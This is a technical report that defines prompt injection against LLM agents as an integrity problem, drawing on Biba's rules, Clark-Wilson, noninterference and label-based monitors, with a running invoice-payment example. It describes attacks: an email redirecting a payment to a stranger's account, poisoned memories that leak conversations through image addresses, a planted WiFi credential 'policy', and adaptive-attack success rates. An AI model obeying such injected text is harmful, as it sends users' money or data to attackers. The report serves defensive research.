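# Classical integrity models and noninterference as foundations for defining prompt injection

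## What is prompt injection, and why treat it as an integrity problem?

Prompt injection is a security failure in software built around large language models, in which untrusted text read by a model makes the system behave in a way its user or operator did not authorize. The name dates from 2022. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software vulnerabilities, lists it first among the risks to applications that use language models. The attacker either types the text into the application (direct injection) or plants it in material the application will retrieve later, such as an email, a web page, a shared document or another program's output (indirect injection). Assistants that read mail and browse the web mainly face indirect injection.

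The underlying mistake, mixing data with commands, is older than the web. Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a whistle could pass for a command. Schneier (2024) recounts in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* that the fix was to move the signals to a separate channel, a design that became standard in the 1980s. SQL injection is the best-known software version, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values so that the database engine never interprets a value as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls it dangerous to expect a similar fix for prompt injection, and the reason is how a language model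 takes its input.

### From text to actions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ)

The surrounding software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the response is complete. The sequence is the model's only input, so there is no separate input for commands, and any token in the sequence can shift the probabilities of what follows.

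A language model on its own produces only text. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions specified in its output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The conversation starts with a system message containing the developer's general instructions, and a request from the user. The program passes this history to the model with a description of the available tools, which are external functions such as "send an email". The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of those functions with particular arguments. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the function, appends the result to the history and calls the model again.

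The program, not the model, sends an email or moves money after parsing some of the model's output as a request. Ordinary code can therefore refuse the request before the program acts on it.

### One context, no boundary

The program stores the history as a list of messages, each with a role: system, user, assistant or tool. But at every turn it flattens the list into a single string and feeds that to the model. This string is the context, meaning all the text a model receives for one response, whatever its sources.

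Tags in the string preserve the roles, and developers intend them to carry authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended ranking, in which system messages outrank user messages and the model should treat tool results as information, not as commands. But the tags are also tokens, and although training can make a model more likely to respect them, nothing enforces them.

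A processor with a no-execute bit can mark regions of memory whose contents it will not run, whatever bytes an attacker writes there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and security firms, points out that a language model has no such separation, because it processes trusted and untrusted text together as one stream. The paper also conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model itself to tell instructions from data. Unlike the lack of an enforced boundary, which is a fact about the architecture, this conjecture is unproven and extrapolates from a long run of broken defences.

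### An invoice, paid three ways

Suppose an office manager tells an assistant, "Pay the invoice that Harrow Paper emailed us." The assistant has three tools, which let it read the firm's email, look up a supplier's bank account in a list of approved suppliers, and send a payment. The firm owes Harrow Paper £1,200. Anyone who knows the firm's email address can send it mail.

If all goes well, the assistant reads the invoice, looks up Harrow Paper, and sends £1,200 to the account on the list.

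Now suppose a stranger has also sent an email saying that Harrow Paper has changed banks and instructing the reader to pay this month's invoice into a new account. The assistant finds the email while searching the mailbox, and the model's next tool call contains the stranger's account number. The correct number was on the approved list, and the model may have looked it up, but nothing in the loop forces the payment to use that number.

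In the last case, the invoice email contains no instruction. It gives the total as £2,100, perhaps because the supplier padded the bill or a stranger forged the message in the supplier's name. The assistant looks up Harrow Paper and sends £2,100 to the correct account.

Most work on defences addresses the second outcome. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), a study of attacks on AI-assisted digital investigations, observes that current defences share the assumption that an injection arrives as an instruction. The detector DataSentinel, for example, inserts its own instruction and raises an alarm if the text under inspection overrides it. A false figure in that text does not override the instruction, so the detector does not flag it.

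In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give an example similar to the invoice, in which an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. If the claim is true, the assistant should act on it. To test detectors on this kind of text, they built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, which asserted an authority to act in one version and made a neutral request in the other. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails in each pair apart, where guessing would score 0.5.

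False claims do not always mislead a model. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment in which planted comments asserting that some code had already passed an audit made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight code-review models. But a code reviewer can check the code itself, while the assistant in the invoice example can get the amount only from the email.

### Integrity and confidentiality

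Computer security distinguishes confidentiality, the protection of data from improper disclosure, from integrity, the protection of data and actions from improper influence. Integrity has narrower senses too, but this one is enough for the invoice example. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, illustrates the difference with a payroll system, where confidentiality stops an employee from finding out the boss's salary and integrity stops the employee from changing their own.

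By that test, the two bad payments are integrity failures. Text that an outsider could write caused the firm to send money to the wrong place, or too much money to the right place, without revealing any of the firm's secrets.

Most of the research literature also describes the attacker's aim as a violation of integrity. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) surveyed 37 papers on attacks and classed 30 as attacks on integrity, mostly ones that hijack an agent's goal or its next action. It classed only four as attacks on confidentiality, and even those are consistent with the integrity view, because a leak caused by injection starts with improper influence. In one real case that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses, an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the "Memories" of the ChatGPT app for macOS. From then on, the app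 sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server by including them in the address of an invisible image. The leak began only after outside text had altered a store that the app treated as the user's own preferences. A rule against disclosure might have stopped the leak, but it would have left the false memory in place.

Kenneth Biba set out his integrity rules in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), the founding document on the subject. The report treats a subsystem as having integrity if it can be trusted to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not that code is good. The outside threats it lists include direct tampering and the supply of false data. The £2,100 invoice therefore counts as a threat to integrity on Biba's account, even though it contains no instruction.

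### Labels and how they combine

A label is a mark on data that records its integrity, its confidentiality or both. The integrity labels used here are "trusted" and "untrusted". They describe where data came from and who could have altered it, not whether it is true. Harrow Paper's invoice is honest but still untrusted, because anyone can write to that mailbox. An account number on the approved list is trusted even if it was mistyped.

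The rules for calculating with labels come from *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976). Its model has a set of classes, a relation specifying which class of information may flow into which, and an operator that gives the class of anything computed from two inputs. Consistency requires several properties. For instance, if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, the policy must also allow it to flow from A to C, since otherwise a program could do in two steps what it may not do in one. With a few more assumptions of this sort, the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound, called their join and written ⊔.

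For integrity, the smallest useful lattice has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U, where ⊑ means "may flow to". Trusted data may flow into untrusted places, but not the reverse. The join T ⊔ T is T, and any join that includes U is U, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted.

Taint tracking is the automatic copying of labels from inputs to everything computed from them. Costa and colleagues build it into the agent loop. Nobody can reliably trace which part of a context produced which part of a response, so their loop takes the cautious course and gives the response the join of the labels on everything in the query. For the invoice the calculation takes two lines:

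```
context      = system message ⊔ user request ⊔ invoice email = T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U
payment call = label of the context that produced it         = U
```

A runtime monitor, which is trusted ordinary code that allows or denies each tool call, can then apply a policy, such as Costa and colleagues' proposed rule that a consequential call may proceed only if its label is T. The monitor would stop the payment to the stranger's account. It would also stop the correct payment of £1,200, because the label doesn't depend on what the email contains, and all three outcomes are labelled U.

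Costa and colleagues also describe richer integrity labels that preserve more information about who could have written the data. Each label is the set of those people, and the join of two labels is the union of their sets. A policy could then treat a message that only a coworker could have written differently from one that anyone on the internet could have written.

Taint tracking can also miss implicit flows. Denning distinguishes these from explicit flows, in which a program transfers a value from one place to another. Her example of an implicit flow is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b starts out nonzero, its final value reveals whether a was zero, even though the program never copies a into b. Agents routinely produce implicit flows. If an email determines whether the assistant makes a payment, the email has influenced the firm's accounts even when every argument of the payment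 came from trusted sources. Costa and colleagues state that their formal guarantee, which concerns secrets, covers only explicit flows.

Biba's 1977 report orders integrity levels the opposite way from the notation used here. It puts high integrity at the top, so permitted flows run downwards, and a process that reads lower-integrity data drops to the minimum of the two levels. Here, T ⊑ U puts untrusted data at the top, so combining data moves the level upwards. Sandhu shows that inverting the order doesn't change which flows the rules permit.

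### Why a definition matters

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, consider a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, the sentence is material to summarise, and an agent that sends the report has fallen for an injection. But the agent should send the report if the user asked it to do what the document requests. A filter that inspects only the sentence must classify it the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

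Without an agreed definition, nobody can say what a defence guarantees or when it has failed. Chang and colleagues argue that published robustness claims are not comparable, since a low attack success rate may reflect a benchmark that covers only a small share of the possible attacks. They classified the contents of nine benchmarks along nine dimensions, such as whether the attack comes through a trusted source or waits for a condition, and found that 13% of the pairwise combinations of categories appeared in none of the benchmarks.

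Fuller benchmarks would help, but *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) notes that no benchmark can show that every attack fails, and attackers who adapted to their target have already beaten twelve published defences. Only a proof could rule out every successful attack, and a proof needs an exact statement to prove. That statement determines which attacks the proof covers. Dongol's criterion covers leaks but not attacks that make an agent act without disclosing anything, so an agent could satisfy it and still pay a stranger on an attacker's instructions.

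The £2,100 invoice is harder to classify. The manager asked the assistant to pay the invoice, and it paid the amount stated. One can argue that she authorized whatever sum the document showed, or only the sum the firm owed. Anyone who tests a defence on this case has to pick one of these readings before counting the result as a success or a failure.

Computer scientists wrote exact statements about improper influence decades before language models existed, and four of these are the classical starting points. The strict form of Biba's 1977 rules forbids a process from reading data of lower integrity than its own or writing data of higher integrity. David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 model allows protected data to change only through certified transactions, and divides sensitive operations among several people. Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, requires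 that changing one class of inputs never changes what an observer sees in a protected class of outputs. In Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov's decentralized label model, each owner sets a policy in the data's label and can relax only that policy.

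## What does integrity mean for a piece of text?

Security textbooks use "integrity" for several properties. *Information Integrity Policies*, by Li, Mao and Zdancewic, starts from one standard textbook's list of eight, which includes "unmodified", "accurate" and "modified only by authorized people". Three senses matter for text that an agent reads. Two are properties of the text: provenance (who wrote it and who could have changed it) and accuracy (whether it matches the world). The third, invariance, is a property of the system that reads the text, and it holds when an attacker's input cannot change the result.

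### Provenance

*A Comparison of Data Integrity Models* (Ivan, 1991) points out that Biba's definition of integrity applies to the components of a system. Biba did not define integrity for data, let alone for text.

MITRE's 1977 report separates direct threats, such as writing into a protected database, from indirect threats, in which a malicious party prepares data or a program that the victim later uses. The report compares indirect threats to poison hidden in food. To stop a direct threat, a system only has to check who is writing to what. To stop an indirect threat, it must know the information's provenance, "both the ultimate source and transfer path", at every access. The stranger's email about Harrow Paper's new bank account is an indirect threat because the stranger never touches the payment tool.

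The labels T and U summarise this history of sources. Biba also set the integrity level of stored data by the damage its sabotage could do. One of his examples is a database of transport routes that many unimportant programs read but that military logistics depends on in an emergency. By that standard, the approved supplier list deserves a high level because a false entry would misdirect money. This potential damage is a reason to restrict who edits the list, but it is not evidence of who has edited it so far.

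### Accuracy

The classical source for accuracy is Clark and Wilson's model, which calls for a periodic check of the data. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (1989), the record of a 1987 meeting about the model, divides this check into two parts. Internal consistency means the records agree with one another, as when a set of accounts balances. External consistency means they agree with the world, so someone checking a stockroom's records has to count what is in the bins. In their comments for the workshop, Clark and Wilson mention the danger of a system that is "internally consistent but divergent from the real world". They also admit that external checks are hard to treat formally because they happen outside the computer.

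Harrow Paper's invoice is internally consistent if its lines add up to the £2,100 total. The assistant can check that sum, but it can't find out from the mailbox how much paper arrived.

Data can also become inaccurate without being changed. The workshop's auditing group observed that data becomes more questionable the longer it goes unchecked. The account number on the approved list may have been right when a clerk typed it but wrong since the supplier changed banks, even though its provenance hasn't changed. Other text can't be checked for accuracy when it is written. Clark and Wilson give the example of forecasts, which nobody can compare with reality until the date arrives. Instructions can never be checked this way, since "pay into the new account" is neither true nor false.

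Integrity can also mean fitness for use, a looser standard than accuracy. Courtney and Ware define data as having integrity to the extent that its quality meets its users' expectations, the most general definition that Sandhu (1993) compares in *On Five Definitions of Data Integrity*. An invoice total rounded to the nearest hundred pounds could meet those expectations for a budget but not for a payment.

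### Invariance

In research on information flow, integrity usually means noninterference. Li and colleagues define it for a program f that takes an untrusted input u and a trusted input t, and produces an untrusted and a trusted output. The program has the property if, for every t and every pair u, u′:

trusted output of f(u, t) = trusted output of f(u′, t)

For the invoice, t is the manager's request together with the approved list, u is whatever outsiders have put in the mailbox, and the trusted output is the payment. The test is to swap one set of emails for another and see whether the payment changes. The test is the same whether or not the emails are true or contain instructions.

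### Two attempts to relate the senses

Li and colleagues sort integrity policies into program correctness, noninterference and data invariants, which are properties that a program must preserve, such as "no file has the date 32 June". They argue that noninterference alone is too weak for integrity, because it controls where data flows but not what a program does to it. In one of their examples, a downloaded component should store a file handle (a number that identifies an open file) and return it later, but it returns the handle minus itself, which is always zero. The component satisfies noninterference because no untrusted input has affected the result, even though the result is garbage. Confidentiality doesn't have this problem, since garbling a secret only makes it safer. An assistant that paid every supplier £5,000 regardless of the emails would likewise satisfy invariance.

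*Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, by Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld, extends this classification by writing an invariant as a triple (e₁, e₂, P), where e₁ and e₂ are expressions evaluated before and after the program runs, respectively, and P is a relation that must hold between their values. "x keeps its value" becomes (x, x, =), and "if x is positive, it stays positive" becomes (x > 0, x > 0, ⇒). Correctness conditions fit the same form, so the paper treats data invariants as special cases of correctness.

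Noninterference does not fit in a triple, because a triple describes one run of the program, whereas noninterference compares two runs with different untrusted inputs. Birgisson and colleagues call the two kinds of policy "inherently distinct". (They use "invariance" for preserved properties and "information flow" for what this report calls invariance.) Inspecting a single payment, however thoroughly, therefore cannot show that the payment would have been the same with other emails in the mailbox.

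They found that one runtime monitor can enforce both kinds of policy. For information flow, though, the monitor is stricter than the definition requires. It blocks a program that copies an untrusted value into a trusted variable and then immediately overwrites that variable with zero, even though the untrusted value has no effect on the result.

### Four texts about one invoice

Suppose again that the firm owes Harrow Paper £1,200, and that the assistant reads one of four texts.

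| Text | Provenance | Accuracy | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memo from the finance director, in a folder only she can edit, giving the sum as £1,500 by mistake | Sound | Fails | Holds, if outsiders' emails cannot change the payment |
| A stranger's email giving the correct sum | Fails | Holds | Fails if the assistant takes the sum from the email |
| A signed email from Harrow Paper with the correct sum, plus an instruction to set up a monthly order | Sound | Holds for the sum; does not apply to the instruction | Fails if the assistant sets up the order |
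| A model's summary giving the correct sum, with no record of where it came from | Lost | Holds, by luck | Depends on who could have influenced the summary |

The memo costs the firm £300 without any attacker, so neither good provenance nor invariance guarantees accuracy.

Invariance fails even though the stranger's email leads to the right payment, because the assistant would have paid £1,900 if the stranger had written £1,900. Someone who checked only the payments would not notice the failure. If the assistant ignores the email and takes the sum from the firm's own ledger, invariance holds, although the email is no more trustworthy than before.

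The signed email has a known author and a true figure, but its text can still steer the assistant. Harrow Paper may state its price but has no authority to place the firm's orders, so the supplier is the attacker with respect to the monthly order. A single label on the whole email cannot distinguish authority over the price from authority over the order.

### The summary that lost its source

Agents routinely produce texts like the fourth one. When a conversation nears the model's length limit, the surrounding program has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the program inserted the summary as a user message, so any document content it included appeared where the user's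 own words belong.

This matters for defences such as Progent, which derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request and blocks everything else. In one test, the user had stated whom to pay, an attacker's notice gave a different account number as plain data, and the user then asked the agent to pay the rent. When Fei and colleagues derived the permissions from a summary written by a frontier model, the policies allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. Policies derived from the user's own words never allowed this payment.

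They also proved a limit on any system that has to judge text without knowing who wrote it. Let P_L be the distribution of everything the system reads when a legitimate source wrote a certain record, and P_A the distribution when an attacker wrote it. Let p_L and p_A be the probabilities that the system then permits an action using the value in that record. Then:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If a forger copies the format and typical values of genuine invoices, and nothing else in the text depends on who wrote the record, the distance is 0. The system must then accept forgeries as often as genuine invoices, and a better prompt or summary cannot change that. Injected instructions are easier to catch because ordinary records don't contain them. The frontier models that Fei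 and colleagues tested flagged injected instructions in their summaries but rarely flagged injected data.

Repeated or well-disguised claims can enter an agent's long-term memory in a similar way. In an example from *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a document says that the standard procedure for staying on the WiFi is to re-enter credentials at a certain web address, and the agent stores this as network policy.

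### What a signature can establish

Fei and colleagues' repair keeps provenance attached to user messages. A trusted program tags each message when it arrives and copies it word for word across the compaction. The agent still reads the summary, but the part that sets permissions receives only the tagged messages. They re-ran 40 attacked episodes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injected instructions, and no attacker action succeeded.

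Their tags are message authentication codes, which only someone with a secret key can compute. A digital signature works similarly, but uses a private key for signing and a public key for checking. Either one shows that a holder of the key approved exactly these bytes. If the key is safe and the firm knows whose it is, the firm can tell who vouched for the text and whether anyone altered it afterwards.

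A signature doesn't establish when the text is valid. A stranger could resend Harrow Paper's signed April invoice in May, and the signature would still verify. The signature also doesn't reveal that a later message, such as a cancellation, is missing. Fei and colleagues needed two further mechanisms for these gaps, one that fixes the order of the messages and one that counts them. They also leave a field untagged when a trusted tool fills it with somebody else's text, because confirming that the tool delivered the text doesn't show that the tool wrote it. A paraphrase has different bytes from the original, so the original's tag cannot verify it.

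A signature does not show that a text is accurate. Li and colleagues mention a correct signature as a possible reason for endorsement, which means deliberately relabelling untrusted data as trusted. That is reasonable if the concern is provenance. But a supplier can sign an inflated bill, and a valid signature on an email gives an assistant no reason to obey every sentence in it.

### Which sense a definition needs

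A definition of prompt injection needs invariance, with provenance to determine which inputs are the attacker's. The injected text has to make the system do something, which can be tested by changing the text and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on agents that query databases, comes close to this by defining prompt injection as untrusted input that changes a model's intended behaviour.

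The same paper proposes a policy based only on provenance, under which unsanitized data should not flow into the prompt. This rule is much easier to enforce than invariance, but it would be too broad as a definition, because an assistant would count as compromised as soon as it opened a stranger's email, whatever it did next.

A more serious alternative is to define integrity as accuracy. *Attacks by Content* (2025) argues that an attacker can subvert an agent without any instruction, by lying to it, leaving out details or presenting a biased selection of facts. The firm loses £900 on the £2,100 invoice whether the email orders the assistant to overpay or misstates the sum. If the damage is the same, the argument goes, the security problem is that the agent believed something false, and the remedy is to check facts.

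It is unclear how often lies work. In *ClawSafety* (2026), repeated attempts to mislead an agent with false figures on web pages all failed, and the attacks that worked changed how the agent interpreted the data. The 91% result with the rent payment shows that a plain false account number can work in other settings.

The argument from false facts still counts against definitions that require an instruction, but not against invariance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), for instance, describes prompt injection as an agent obeying data it was only meant to read, as if that data were an instruction. This leaves out the £2,100 invoice. Invariance covers that case, because changing the figure in the email changes the payment. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) takes a similarly broad view, treating injected instructions as one category of a wider failure in which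 a model mistakes an attacker's data for some other part of its context.

A definition based on accuracy would also fail on the other texts. The finance director's typing error would count as an attack, while the correct sum through which the stranger controlled a payment would not. The definition would not apply to the instruction to set up a monthly order.

Accuracy works better than invariance for telling the honest invoice from the padded one. An outsider's email set the amount in both cases, so both payments violate strict invariance, and an assistant that obeyed it could never take an amount from an invoice. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by requiring invariance only under changes that leave the correct answer the same. The other solution is to establish what the manager authorized. If she left the amount to the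 invoice, the £2,100 payment is ordinary invoice fraud, and the firm should compare invoices with its purchase orders. If she did not, the payment is a prompt injection, which nobody can detect without knowing the true debt.

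## What do Biba's rules demand of an agent that reads untrusted text?

Kenneth Biba's rules allow or refuse an access solely by comparing the program's integrity level with that of the data it tries to use. They don't check the content itself, such as whether an invoice is padded. Biba's 1977 MITRE report sets out three mandatory policies, which users cannot relax. The policies differ in what happens when a program reads something less trusted than itself.

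### The three policies

Biba divides a system into subjects, which are the programs that act, and objects, which hold the data. Every subject s and object o has an integrity level, i(s) or i(o). This section keeps Biba's direction, in which a higher level means more integrity, so U < T. All three policies share two rules:

```
write:    s may modify o      only if  i(o)  ≤ i(s)
invoke:   s₁ may invoke s₂    only if  i(s₂) ≤ i(s₁)
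```

The write rule stops a program from altering data more trusted than itself, and the invoke rule stops it from getting a more trusted program to do so on its behalf. The policies differ on reading because each is based on a different kind of trust in the program. The right-hand column below follows *Integrity*, a Purdue University lecture on Biba's models.

| Policy | What s may read | What the policy assumes about s |
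|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | Only objects with i(s) ≤ i(o) | Its output deserves its level if its inputs do |
| Low-water mark | Anything, but i(s) then drops to min(i(s), i(o)) | Its output deserves the level of its worst input, up to its own |
| Ring | Anything, and i(s) stays the same | Its output deserves its level whatever it reads |

Biba recommended strict integrity, and the name "Biba model" usually refers to that policy alone, as Young notes in *Modeling Integrity*, another lecture.

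Strict integrity and the low-water mark give the same guarantee. Suppose information travels from object o₁ to object oₙ₊₁ through a chain of subjects, where each sₖ reads oₖ and then modifies oₖ₊₁. Under strict integrity, the write and read rules together give, at every link,

i(oₖ₊₁) ≤ i(sₖ) ≤ i(oₖ)

It follows that i(oₙ₊₁) ≤ i(o₁), so information never reaches an object more trusted than the one it came from. Under the low-water mark, the second inequality holds because reading oₖ leaves sₖ at or below the level of oₖ. The ring policy does not impose the second inequality, so it lacks this guarantee.

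The proof doesn't depend on what a subject computes. The inequality holds even if the subject is a language model that samples its words at random and obeys every instruction an attacker writes, which is why the rules suit language models so well. The rules do require a tamper-proof monitor that checks every access and starts from correct labels. They also don't guarantee that a trusted program works properly. Biba assumed that somebody had already established this, and a model that has read only trusted text can still enter the wrong sum.

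### The invoice under each policy

For the assistant that pays Harrow Paper, the subject is the conversation, meaning the model and everything in its context. The manager's request and the approved supplier list are at level T, and the email is at U. The firm's bank account is an object at level T, and sending a payment modifies it.

Under strict integrity, an assistant at level T may not open the email, because T ≤ U is false. At level U, it could read both the email and the list, but it could not pay. Reading the email requires i(s) ≤ U and paying requires T ≤ i(s), so no level allows both. The refusal leaves the assistant at T, and it can ask the manager to type in the amount.

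The low-water mark lets the assistant get further:

```
read the manager's request      i(s) = min(T, T) = T
look up the approved account    i(s) = min(T, T) = T
read the invoice email          i(s) = min(T, U) = U
send £1,200                     needs T ≤ i(s), but i(s) = U
```

The monitor refuses the last step. The agent loop of Costa and colleagues applies the same policy in the opposite notation.

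Unlike under strict integrity, order matters here. The assistant could pay the rent and then open the mail, but not the other way round. MITRE's report calls this behaviour "rather disagreeable", since a program can inadvertently cut off its own access to objects it needs, and only reinitializing it restores that access. For an agent, that means starting a new conversation. An outsider whose email the assistant opens early in the day can therefore stop it from making payments until somebody restarts it. The assistant can't ask a second agent, still at level T, to make the payment instead, because the invoke rule forbids that too.

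The ring policy allows all four steps. The assistant reads the email, stays at T and pays whatever amount the model chooses into whatever account it chooses. The policy still protects objects above the assistant's level, such as the monitor's settings. But it leaves the program responsible for checking what it reads. MITRE's report adds that some form of program verification must show that the program does this correctly, and no such proof exists for a language model.

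An agent that has a fixed list of permitted tools and otherwise relies on its model's training is in the same position, with training in place of the proof. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, collect evidence on how well training works. In one test of Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, attackers who adapted to the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. They conclude that training gives no guarantee, but not that it always fails.

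Later models do better on fixed attacks. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4, on the 105 attacks in the Slack portion of AgentDojo, and every model resisted all of them without a policy. But they cite OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red, which consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. So they simulated the worst case by rewriting the prompts of the agents that read injected text, so that those agents had only the attacker's instructions to follow. Between 16% and 42% of the injections then succeeded without a policy, depending on the model, but none succeeded under a low-water mark policy in 735 attempts per model.

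### Two models at different levels

No single subject can both read the email and make the payment, but two subjects can divide the work. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a privileged model that plans and has tools but never sees untrusted content, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, sits between them. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes the pattern as an instance of Biba's ban on reading lower-integrity data.

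The invoice then takes four steps:

1. The planning model asks for Harrow Paper's latest email. The controller fetches it, stores the text as `$VAR1` and gives the planner only that name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to find the total in `$VAR1`. The controller stores the answer as `$VAR2`, again without showing it to the planner.
3. The planner looks up the approved account, which it may see because the list is trusted.
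4. The planner requests a payment of `$VAR2` to that account, and the controller fills in the number.

Biba's invoke rule shows why the controller is necessary. In MITRE's model, a call that returns an answer consists of two invocations, one in each direction, so each program must have the right to invoke the other. Under strict integrity, a planner at T may invoke a reader at U, but the reader may not invoke the planner to return its answer. The controller avoids this problem by holding the answer itself. It reads untrusted data and then changes the firm's bank balance, which only the ring policy would allow, so someone has to trust it to copy a value without being influenced by it. That trust is reasonable because the controller is only a few hundred lines of ordinary code.

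The stranger's email about a new bank account now has no effect, since the planner never reads it and takes the account from the list. The £2,100 total still goes through. Seip and colleagues note that, in general, the pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values that the actions use. Two later systems, FIDES and CaMeL, add checks on the values.

The planner also can't react to what the email contains, such as an "invoice" that is really a reminder for a bill the firm has already paid, a total in dollars, or two invoices in one message. If the manager says "do what Harrow Paper asks in its email", the planner can't make a plan, because it can't read the request. Seip and colleagues call such data-dependent tasks "impossible by construction". They also measured the loss for agents that work from a screen. With Qwen3.8-27B, an agent whose planner saw nothing of the screen completed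 18.5% of the tasks in one test set. Their own system completed 86.2%, by showing the planner the regions outsiders cannot write to and by upgrading some values after checking them.

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories, such as "invoice", "reminder" or "other", the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. This restores some of the planner's judgement, but it also lets whoever wrote the email choose the category, and Seip and colleagues argue that even a single bit can be enough to make a planner take the branch the attacker wants. Willison called the design "pretty bad" because it is complex and makes the user's experience worse.

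### Label creep

Under the low-water mark, a conversation's level can fall but never rise. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove this for agents with a short formula. If a conversation starts with label L₀ and then admits items with labels a₁, …, aₙ, its final label is

L₀ ∧ a₁ ∧ … ∧ aₙ

where ∧ gives the more restrictive combination of two labels. However much trusted text follows an untrusted item, the result stays at U.

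Over time this produces label creep, in which restrictive labels spread through a system until the monitor blocks much of its ordinary work. Persistent memory makes this worse because an agent that has read one email in a conversation writes its notes at level U. When the agent reads those notes in a later conversation, that conversation drops to U before the agent has opened any mail. Biba foresaw this problem when he considered a variant policy that also lowers the level of any object a less trusted program modifies. He warned that careless programs would leave every subject and object at the lowest level of anything they had accessed.

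Better design can reduce the share of tool calls affected by restrictive labels, but even the ideal layout did not eliminate the loss in simulations by Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026). In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, they simulated groups of agents sharing a task of 20 tool calls, some of which introduce a restrictive label, and measured the share of calls that introduce such a label or run under one. The simulations used no language model, so the results describe how labels spread, not how real agents perform. Routing messages through intermediaries increased the share of affected calls, because every agent along the way picks up the label. With five agents and four label-introducing calls, the share was about 5 percentage points higher with one central coordinator than with direct communication. Spreading the work over more agents reduced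 the share, as did giving the risky tools to particular agents, but in a fully connected group the number of links to monitor grows with the square of the number of agents.

Another approach is to keep the main conversation away from the untrusted text. In Kravchenko and colleagues' system, an agent that needs to read an email starts a disposable copy of its conversation. The copy reads the email, drops to U and sends back an answer in a fixed format, while the original keeps its integrity level. Biba's only remedy for a contaminated program was to reinitialize it, but here the original conversation stays clean and can continue. The copy can still return a false value in the correct format, and Kravchenko and colleagues let whoever configures the system decide whether to trust that value. Zhou and colleagues also use a separate agent, but theirs may keep its tools until it reads something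 untrusted, so it can do more than Willison's quarantined model.

Some of the label creep comes from text that had no effect on the output. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced each tool call and drops the labels of the rest. On an agent built on Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of these unnecessary labels, but in 3.9% of episodes it also dropped labels it should have kept. Biba's rule never makes this mistake because it assumes that everything in the context influenced the output. To remove unnecessary labels, a system has to look inside the model and estimate which inputs influenced the output, so its guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate.

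### Low-water marks in an agent's memory

Several memory systems from 2026 label each stored item separately, so that one bad web page doesn't make everything an agent remembers untrusted. *AgentKernel* (2026) contrasts this with designs in which an entire session inherits the worst label. Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit use of Biba's rule in *ClawMMU*, a design they have not yet built. It is named after the memory management unit, the hardware that checks a program's permissions whenever the program accesses memory.

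ClawMMU labels each piece of memory with its owner, the tasks that may use it, its origins and its authority. Authority runs from Evidence, which the model may read but may not use to justify an action, up to Policy, which covers the user's own messages. Web pages and tool results enter as Evidence. A summary or other derived item gets the lowest authority among its inputs, and a task may use it only if the task could use every input.

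ClawMMU also counts the model itself as an input with the lowest authority, so whatever the model writes is Evidence, even if it has read only the user's messages. Biba's low-water mark instead assumes that a program does not introduce bad data of its own. The Purdue University lecture points out that this assumption matters more for integrity than for secrecy, because a program can't leak a secret it has never read but can produce a false account number without reading anything. Language models do this often enough that treating their output as Evidence seems safer.

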